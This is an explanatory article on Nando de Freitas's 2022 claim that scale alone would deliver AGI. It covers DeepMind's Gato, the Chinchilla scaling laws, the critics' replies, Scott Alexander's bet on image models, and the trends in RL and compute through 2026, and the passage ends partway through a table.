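# Nando de Freitas's 2022 claim that "The Game is Over" and only scale remained

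## May 2022: the Gato model and the thread

On 12 May 2022 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, released Gato, a single neural network that can play video games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Two days later Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had overseen the project, wrote on Twitter (now X) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had become a matter of scale. AGI usually means AI that matches human ability across most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. DeepMind has pursued it since its founding in 2010. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computation. The belief that scaling known methods is enough for AGI is now called scaling maximalism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "Scaling-Uber-Alles" in his reply to de Freitas, *The New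 Science of Alt Intelligence*.

### The thread

De Freitas was replying to Tristan Greene's 13 May article in The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), which argued that Gato was no step towards AGI. The Next Web later printed the reply in full. It begins, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" De Freitas then wrote that the work was about making models "bigger, safer, compute efficient, faster at sampling", and his open-ended list also included "smarter memory, more modalities, INNOVATIVE DATA, on/offline".

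In his second post, de Freitas wrote, "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." He said these problems needed research and gave the example of S4, a network design for longer memory. He saw no need for philosophy about symbols, because he considered symbols just tools that large networks can make and use without trouble.

In the last posts, de Freitas wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", without explaining about what. TweakTown's *Google DeepMind claims they're close to achieving human-level AI* presents this as a reference to Sutskever's remark, a few months earlier, that the large neural networks of the time may be slightly conscious. De Freitas wrote that Rich Sutton "is right too", but that the lesson "ain't bitter but rather sweet", and said he had learned it from Geoffrey Hinton a decade before.

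The lesson comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Sutton (2019). Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Programs succeeded at Go 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built knowledge of words and phonemes. Sutton reasoned that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it do better over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

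Sutton's essay gives good support to de Freitas's case against building symbols in by hand, but much less to his claim that "The Game is Over". Sutton compared how different kinds of methods fared over decades, and did not claim that the learning methods of 2019 were sufficient. He also recommended both learning and search, and Gato did not search when it acted.

De Freitas was more guarded when people questioned him. Alex Dimakis, a machine-learning researcher, asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person cannot tell the machine from a human. "Far still," he replied, according to Cuthbertson's (2022) report in The Independent, *'The Game is Over'*. He also wrote that safety was "of paramount importance" and "probably the biggest challenge we face". The report's headline described DeepMind as "on verge of achieving human-level AI", and the article paraphrased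 him as saying that Gato only needed scaling up. Neither claim is in the thread, which gives no date or probability for AGI and does not define it. Two of Gato's other developers avoided making predictions. In an interview quoted on downes.ca, Jackie Kay compared such predictions to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed said that most machine-learning people "will studiously avoid answering".

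De Freitas made three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Solving the listed problems will deliver AGI.
- The listed problems are problems of scaling.
- AI does not need "philosophy about symbols" to get there.

De Freitas's list could lead to AGI without being about scale. If better memory requires an invention, for instance, AGI might arrive by his route and still depend heavily on something other than scale. His remark about symbols also combines a factual claim, that large networks can learn to handle symbols, with a judgement about which research is worth doing. Even if a network handles symbols well, researchers might still learn something useful from asking how it does so.

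### How Gato works

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), which de Freitas co-wrote, describes Gato as a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. Gato has 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text, and predicts the next one. Gato's developers used the same method but converted other kinds of data into tokens too.

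A standard tokenizer splits text into word fragments and gives each a number from 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Joint torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, vary continuously, so the developers compressed each value into the range from −1 to 1 and sorted it into one of 1,024 equal bins. They numbered the bins from 32,000 to 33,023 to avoid overlap with the text tokens. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed them in row by row, so an 80-by-64-pixel image takes up 20 tokens. For a game or a robot, each moment becomes a set of observation tokens, followed by a separator and the action tokens. The developers joined these moments in chronological order into one flat sequence.

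During training, Gato predicts each token from those before it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Only text and action tokens count towards the penalty, so Gato takes images and sensor readings as input but does not learn to predict them. In a game, it therefore learns to predict what the player did at each point.

The recordings used to train Gato came mostly from other programs. For each simulated environment, Reed and colleagues recorded a specialist agent, usually one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. Gato itself did not learn by trial and error. The researchers kept the episodes that reached at least 80 percent of the specialist's best sustained score. Recordings of this sort made up about 85 percent of the training mix, and text and captioned images made up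 the rest.

Gato first receives a prompt, normally part of a successful demonstration, that identifies the task. The environment then supplies an observation, and Gato generates an action one token at a time. Software converts the tokens into a button press or a set of torques, the environment advances one step, and the cycle repeats. The prompt, observations and actions must all fit in a context of 1,024 tokens, the most the model can consider at once.

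Gato was trained on 604 tasks. Its developers scored each simulated control task on a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for the specialist agent that Gato learned to imitate. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks, which is unusual breadth for one set of parameters. But the scores measure imitation on tasks it had trained on, and 50 is halfway from random play to the specialist's level. Gato was weaker at conversation, and Reed and colleagues describe its replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

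### The items on the list

Most of the items in de Freitas's first post correspond to something Gato could not yet do, and only one item is size.

"Bigger" means more parameters. DeepMind had limited Gato to about 1.2 billion so that it could control a real robot in real time. "Compute efficient" means getting a better model from the same number of arithmetic operations. "Faster at sampling" means a trained model takes less time to produce its output. The robot arm needed a command every 0.05 seconds. Reed and colleagues had to cut the context on the robot to a single timestep and generate all the tokens of an action at once to get near that speed, and Gato still overran the limit by about 0.01 seconds.

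Gato's most pressing need was "smarter memory". Its context held 1,024 tokens, and one image could take more than a hundred, so in some environments the context covered only a few moments. The developers had hoped to teach Gato new tasks by putting a demonstration in the prompt, as users do with language models, but too little of a demonstration fitted. They blamed the transformer's attention mechanism, which compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a sequence quadruples the computation.

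S4, described in Gu, Goel and Ré's *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), avoids that comparison by keeping a running summary of the sequence, a fixed-length list of numbers. At every step it multiplies the summary by a matrix, adds the contribution of the new input and computes an output from the result. With an arbitrary matrix this works poorly, because the influence of early inputs fades or explodes. S4 starts from a special family of matrices that Gu and other researchers had derived earlier to preserve a signal's history. Replacing a random matrix with one of these had raised an earlier model's accuracy on an image task from 60 to 98 percent. S4 added an efficient way to do these calculations, so that the amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the sequence.

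S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,384 steps. It reached 88 percent accuracy, while all earlier models had done no better than guessing. It also generated text and images about 60 times faster than standard models. But Gu and colleagues found it slightly worse than transformers at ordinary language modelling.

"More modalities" means more kinds of input and output; Gato could take in images but not generate them. "Innovative data" points to a shortage of data for control tasks, for which Reed and colleagues noted that no dataset existed comparable in size to the text on the web. They suggested learning from web videos, which show what happens but don't record which buttons anyone pressed. "On/offline" most likely refers to learning online, from the results of the model's own actions, or offline, from a fixed set of recordings, as Gato did.

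"Safer" is an odd item in a list of "scaling challenges", because a larger model is not automatically safer. Reed and colleagues expected safety to become harder with agents that operate in many kinds of body, and they called the tools for limiting harm from such agents underdeveloped.

The thread is much less crude than its slogan. S4 replaces the central mechanism of the transformer, yet de Freitas counted it as work on scaling. He seems to have used "scale" to mean anything that lets a general learning system grow, including new architectures and training methods. This makes the claim more plausible but also harder to refute, especially since his list ends in an ellipsis and almost any later advance could count as an item on it. The only thing he clearly excluded was the study of symbols.

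### What Gato showed about scale

Reed and colleagues trained Gato in three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. At any given number of training tokens, the larger models did better on the tasks in the training set. This is the paper's most direct evidence for scaling, and it comes from three models across a fifteenfold range of sizes.

New tasks are a better test of generality, and Gato's results on them were mixed. The developers withheld four tasks from training, then trained the 364-million-parameter model further on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared versions with different pretraining data, including one with none.

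| Withheld task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing up a pole on a cart) | Training on all data worked best; text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembly (simulated robot arm) | Training on all data worked best by a small margin; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Data from the same family of mazes was already enough to come near the maximum; text and images alone helped |
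| Atari Boxing | The network with no earlier training did best |

The proposed explanation for the Boxing result is that the game looks like nothing else in the data. That may well be right, but if a system's earlier learning helps only with new tasks that resemble old ones, its ability is narrower than the word "generalist" suggests.

The results with the robot arm were more encouraging. Gato's stacking data showed only red blocks going onto blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time on the real robot, compared with 0.5 percent for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. In simulation, larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, which is evidence that size helps with new tasks too. But when Reed and colleagues varied the earlier training data in that simulation, the version that had seen only block-stacking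 data did best overall, so training on hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato better at stacking.

Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games. A specialist with the same architecture and the same 1.18 billion parameters, trained only on 51 Atari games, did so on 44, and the recordings it learned from for the other seven were themselves below human level. Reed and colleagues reasoned that the generalist lacked capacity, and took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. But the 51 games made up less than a tenth of Gato's training mix, so it may have had too little practice at them. In either case, training a model of this size on many other tasks as well lowered its Atari performance. The paper has no larger Gato, so the expectation that more parameters would fix this was untested.

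### Scaling laws

The confidence behind such forecasts came from language models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published one from DeepMind two months before the thread, after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

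L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the average penalty per token when the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

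Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that these values were off because the original fitting program had stopped too early and rounding had added to the error. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these, ten times the parameters cuts the size term to about 45 percent of what it was, and ten times the data cuts the data term to about 43 percent. Each further cut of the same proportion requires another tenfold increase.

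The formula also shows why scaling could not consist only of making models bigger. DeepMind's earlier language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. They concluded that the best way to use more computation is to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, which works out at around 20 tokens per parameter.

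Training Gato took an estimated 3.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It ran for 1 million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens. Each token required roughly six operations for each of the model's 1.18 billion parameters, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), or about 85 times as many. GPT-3 was trained on fewer tokens, 300 billion, but had almost 150 times the parameters. When de Freitas called for scale, Gato was far smaller than what the industry had already built, so there was obvious room to grow.

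At about 440 tokens per parameter, Gato was also very small for the amount of data it had processed. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained a model of about 5.6 billion parameters. The rule comes from text, so it may not carry over to robot data, and it was not meant for Gato's situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers who want a model that takes little compute to run deliberately go far above it.

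None of this shows that lower loss leads to AGI. A loss of 1.97 means that Chinchilla gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14 percent. A perfect predictor, with a loss of 1.82, would reach about 16 percent. Anything more that a larger model of this kind could learn lies within that gap, and the formula doesn't distinguish better reasoning from better memory for rare names. Extrapolation adds uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a 2026 paper, tested the formula on larger training runs than those used to fit it and found that its predictions worsened as the difference in computation grew.

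Loss is still informative about ability. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. But the gains were uneven, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 32 percent in college mathematics, where Gopher had scored 37. For an agent that has to act, loss can be a poor guide to ability. Reed and colleagues chose not to report Gato's loss on held-out data because they had found that it did not correlate well with Gato's scores on the held-out tasks.

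## The replies of 2022

### The press coverage

The Independent's headline attributed de Freitas's opinion to DeepMind, but Cuthbertson's article cites no statement from the company. The article also joins parts of two posts into one quotation and changes "Solving these scaling challenges" to "Solving these challenges", removing the word that marked the whole list as problems of scale. It leaves out de Freitas's next sentence, where he said that research on these problems was needed, so a reader could easily conclude that only bigger computers were missing.

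The Next Web printed the thread in full but introduced it as news that humanity was apparently about to solve AGI "within our lifetimes", though de Freitas had given no timeframe. MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022) criticised the "breathless press coverage" and pointed to a smaller advance. Gato learned many tasks at once, whereas DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero had to forget Go before it could learn chess.

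### Marcus's argument

Marcus started from errors that no competent person makes. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that draws pictures from descriptions, had failed to draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube". In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) had given it 14 deliberately hard prompts and looked at ten images for each. At least one image was fully correct for five of the prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct images. Gato made similar mistakes. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus reported that it offered three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, two of which described players who were not in the picture.

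Marcus traced such errors back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker, in separate articles, described how neural networks failed at compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and their arrangement. Models had since grown enormously, but the same kinds of failure remained. He thought this might call for "a fundamental rethink".

He also called it "sheer inductive folly" to conclude that deep learning would solve everything because it had done very well at games and speech recognition. He argued that AGI would need ideas from the study of human cognition, such as how people reason, understand the physical world and acquire language. He used the cubes to dispute de Freitas's remark that big networks handle symbols without trouble, since "red cube on blue cube" is a symbolic description and the best systems still got it wrong.

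The cube example is weaker than it looks, because DALL-E 2's particular design probably explains part of the failure. Marcus himself noted that an older model did better on the same prompt. His warning that past success does not guarantee future success also applies to failure, since a method that failed in smaller models may still solve the remaining problems. The errors also do not show that psychology will supply whatever is missing. By Marcus's own account, his examples of success, Deep Blue at chess and AlphaGo at Go, owed little to human intelligence.

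Marcus conceded that "Scaling-Uber-Alles" was "not entirely fair" as a name, because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. But he objected that nothing on de Freitas's list of what else was needed came from psychology, linguistics or philosophy, except perhaps "smarter memory".

In a follow-up later in 2022 on how scaling maximalism might end, Marcus wrote that de Freitas had never replied. Marcus suggested that the world might not contain enough data. A new proof suggested that language models would need an infeasible amount of text to extract meaning, though Marcus thought it made too many assumptions to be "taken as gospel". He also wrote that computing power might run out. A manuscript he was contributing to estimated that scaling up on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, would take just over a quarter of US electricity consumption.

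Some important tasks might not improve with scale. Laura Ruis and colleagues had tested whether models understood implied answers, such as "I wore gloves" meaning "no" when someone asks whether you left fingerprints. The best model scored 80.6 percent, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus wrote that a ceiling of about 80 percent on even one such task "might spell game over for scaling". But 80.6 percent was the best score so far, and the result did not show that it was a ceiling.

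### Other views of Gato and scale

In his original article for The Next Web, Greene compared Gato to a console with 600 video games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. He saw Gato as a bundle of narrow models that could not learn anything new without training. The comparison is partly unfair, because the games on a console are independent, while Gato's training helped it with new tasks that resembled old ones. Jacob Andreas of MIT told MIT Technology Review that AI was "still quite far" from adapting to tasks unlike those in its training. He added that bigger models would still lack lifelong learning, in which a system applies what it has learned once to all its other decisions. Greene later guessed that AGI would arrive in the early to mid 2100s.

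Some machine-learning practitioners doubted anyone would ever have reason to use a system like Gato. Its developers had to train specialist agents first, so a user with a new task could further train the nearest specialist instead, with less computation. Others answered that the specialists might not be available, since demonstrations can also come from people or from programs that no longer exist. They also expected a larger Gato to start transferring skills between distant tasks. A few thought the same design with ten to a thousand times the parameters could become an early form of AGI. Gato's results support the sceptics' view, but only for a model of 1.2 billion parameters.

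Views differed inside DeepMind too. Murray Shanahan, a researcher there, wrote that he saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation, and Marcus quoted him with approval. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Gato could be "scaled up massively" and that DeepMind was in the middle of doing so, according to a transcript by the pseudonymous writer gwern. Hassabis did not say that scaling would be enough for AGI, so his remarks were compatible with Shanahan's.

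On 17 May Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a numbered list of what he called "obvious facts" (reproduced in Choe, 2022, *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*). He wrote that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, because some fundamental concepts were still missing. A few might be close, such as a more general form of self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. But he wrote that nobody knew how many more were needed, so "we can't predict how long it's going to take" (quoted in The Decoder, *General AI through scaling*). He also wrote that "there is no such thing as AGI", since even humans are specialised, though he allowed that human-level AI might be a useful goal.

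LeCun and de Freitas both expected more research to be necessary, but they disagreed about whether it had to produce new fundamental concepts. The thread is too vague to tell whether an invention like S4 would count as such a concept.

In *Scaling False Peaks*, the software consultant Kevlin Henney (2022) doubted that any system can scale very far on one principle. He compared Gato to a false summit, a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. A small business can run on spreadsheets, he wrote, but nobody builds a company like Amazon with bigger spreadsheets. He suspected that AGI might come from scaling down, because people learn with so little data and energy. In a lifetime, a person hears and reads about a billion words, and a brain uses at most 10 megawatt-hours, about a hundredth of the estimated energy for training GPT-3.

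Henney also saw a hint in the shrinking size of models, from 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 to 3.5 billion in DALL-E 2 and 1.2 billion in Gato. But these models do different jobs, and Chinchilla, which outperformed the larger Gopher, would have been a better example.

### Alexander's reply to Marcus

The blogger Scott Alexander thought that Marcus's examples supported scaling. In *My Bet*, he described a cycle: a new model appears, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails, a bigger model does those tasks a year or two later, and critics find slightly harder ones. In June 2022 he took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests and gave them to the latest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He gave it 4.5 points on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since a system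 can improve on every published example and still lack something essential.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the general kind of failure mattered, not the particular sentences. His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had re-tested only the items that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer one handled worse. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of size, because the newer version was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback.

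In a second essay, Alexander argued that failures in small models are weak evidence about large ones. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, which he called the "irresponsible answer". If a network a thousand times smaller than the brain reasons better than one a hundred thousand times smaller, he saw no reason to rule out that a brain-sized one would reason well. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63. One child is a small sample, but Alexander used the result to argue that making such mistakes doesn't show that a mind lacks some special component.

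His forecasts were more cautious than his tone. He gave a 90 percent chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66 percent chance that it would do so without anyone deliberately adding the sort of symbolic systems Marcus wanted. Although he was a prominent defender of scaling, he gave only a 40 percent chance that it would arrive with no further paradigm shift, apart from necessities such as sensors, actuators and larger attention windows. That last scenario is close to de Freitas's position, because the exceptions resemble the "more modalities" and "smarter memory" on de Freitas's list.

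In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90 percent, compared with Alexander's implied 60 percent. He put the chance that it needed symbol manipulation at 80 percent, and read Alexander's estimate as 34 percent. That 34 percent includes the 10 percent chance that AGI would not descend from deep learning at all, so Alexander's real figure lay somewhere between 24 and 34 percent.

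The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name tasks that GPT-10 would still fail if nobody added new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. This test is hard to apply because developers rarely change only a model's size.

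Aaronson also published an exchange with Pinker on his blog. Pinker separated the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether enlarging such models is a good way to build better AI. He thought the evidence was clear that people do not think like GPT-3, because it needed about half a trillion words of training, while children speak fairly well after three years. He did not think Marcus and Davis had to commit to one fixed test, since scientists normally devise sharper tests as they learn more.

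Pinker thought the second question was badly posed. He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, which means there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He asked why anyone would want the best driving system to also be a good babysitter. If he is right, de Freitas's claim has no definite meaning. But the objection is weaker against the usual definition of AGI, which doesn't require a single all-purpose mechanism. Pinker also doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, though he admitted that such networks had already proved his intuitions about their abilities wrong.

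### The bet on image models

Vitor, one of Alexander's readers, thought that DALL-E 2 had trouble with complex scenes because it lacked an internal model of the world. In June 2022 Alexander bet him $100 that image models would overcome this trouble within three years. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model five prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms and a llama with a bell on its tail, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was right "in every particular". Gwern would settle any disagreement.

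Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff judge the pictures. The staff accepted only one of the three Alexander had counted as successes, and he withdrew his claim.

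| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 by Alexander's count, 1 by Surge AI's |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 by Surge AI's count |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 by Alexander's count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Progress was faster than Vitor expected but slower than many forecasters predicted. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the community put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90 percent, but no model won that year. In June 2025 gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

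Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, had objected to the test itself. Five prompts are very few, and ten attempts at each is generous. Suppose a model draws any given scene correctly one time in ten. It has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 77 percent chance of passing on three or more of the five prompts, so it would probably win. Marcus preferred Winoground, a set of 1,600 items in which a model must match images to captions that use the same words in a different order. No model in the original study did much better than chance, while people scored about 90 percent. But Winoground tests understanding of finished pictures, which is a different skill from drawing them.

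Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, so it did not need the generous rules. This is good evidence against the idea that errors like the misplaced cubes are a permanent limit of neural networks. It is weaker evidence about compositionality in general, because the prompts had been public for three years and developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o also failed a longer prompt that Alexander devised. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but quickly found new scenes that GPT-4o got wrong, such as a stage with a three-headed bear and a five-legged dog.

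The terms also allowed any design to win, so the result cannot show that size alone made the difference. GPT-4o draws images with a network that also handles text, whereas DALL-E 2 was a separate image generator. De Freitas could count this change as "more modalities" and therefore as scaling, while Marcus could count it as a new idea. Five pictures are also not evidence for or against Marcus's larger claim that AGI will require lessons from human cognition.

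## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over what scaling can do

### The pretraining slowdown

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to the model that Marcus and Alexander had argued about. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for longer than any other model. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. A long lead can mean that a model was a great advance or that its successors were slow to arrive, and by late 2024 people in the industry were worrying about GPT-4's successors.

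In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an audience that scaling laws are observations, not physical laws. Marcus quoted both men in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

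A model can disappoint even if the scaling law holds. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute, divided evenly between parameters and data, removes about a third of the loss that separates a model from a perfect predictor. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so a laboratory whose models follow the formula exactly still gets a smaller improvement from ten times the compute.

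In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But "current approaches" is vague, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on whether the phrase covers the training methods that laboratories were then starting to use. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model.

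### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

That further training was largely reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. OpenAI's first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical version of the method:

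1. The model receives a mathematics problem and writes 16 separate solutions, including its reasoning.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average score from each solution's score. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the positive solutions more likely and those in the negative ones less likely.
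5. The updated model moves on to new problems.

If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method is also wasteful because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive only a single score at the end, which doesn't show which step made the difference.

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Each token becomes part of its context, so it can build on, check or abandon earlier steps. Khatri and colleagues allowed up to 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for the solution. Each token takes roughly the same computation, so a model that uses the whole allowance does about seven times as much computation as one that writes only the solution. Developers pay for training once, but this extra computation adds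 to the cost of every answer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts RL as scaling. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the scaling hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 included RL as well as pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, said of RL on the same podcast in November 2025 that he "wouldn't even call it scaling". He also said that when someone finds a wholly different way to train models, it becomes unclear whether they are scaling or just using their resources.

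De Freitas's list was broad enough to include both RL, which is a form of "online" learning, and long reasoning, which is more practical when a model is "faster at sampling". On a narrower meaning of scale, though, the change counts against him, because laboratories got reasoning models by changing what the model was trained to do and then scaling that, rather than by making GPT-4 bigger.

### What more RL compute buys

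Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip, on finding out whether RL improves as predictably as pretraining. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and, after every 100 training steps, measured how often the model solved them. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

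R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made three quarters of that gain at three times M and 90 percent at nine times M.

The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000 closely. This is good evidence that RL can scale predictably, but only towards a limit. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, so no amount of further training on that data would be expected to take that model much past 61 percent.

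A better method, doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which more compute alone could not have done. Using a much larger model also helped. It matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). The study therefore supports both continued scaling of models and continued research on methods.

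It is less clear whether RL teaches a model new ways to reason or helps it choose better among the ones it already has. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two open models before and after RL training on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, RL made the model more reliable but less varied. The trained model was more likely to solve a problem on one try but solved fewer of the problems when it had 1,024 tries at each. But on BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, RL raised one model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one try and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

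Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions to 240 questions by strategy. In 16 attempts at a question, the original model used an average of 3.24 strategies and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the original's 16 attempts at the same question. This does not prove that RL created those strategies, because the original might have used them if given more attempts. The training also lasted only 200 steps, compared with 7,400 in Khatri and colleagues' longest run.

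### Compute or better algorithms

Researchers try to estimate how much compute and efficiency have each contributed to progress by comparing their growth rates. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts this efficiency gain at two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives annual growth of fourfold for compute and sixfold for efficiency. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

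Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in "effective compute", the amount of compute a developer would have needed with the old methods. With fivefold compute and sixfold efficiency, it grows 30-fold a year. Because the factors multiply, their shares can be compared by adding their logarithms. Log₁₀ 5 is 0.70 and log₁₀ 6 is 0.78, so compute's share is 0.70 out of 1.48, or 47 percent.

| Estimate | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Compute's share on a log scale |
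|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 5× | 2× | 10× | 70% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 5× | 6× | 30× | 47% |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 4× | 6× | 24× | 44% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess, with fivefold compute | 5× | 10× | 50× | 41% |

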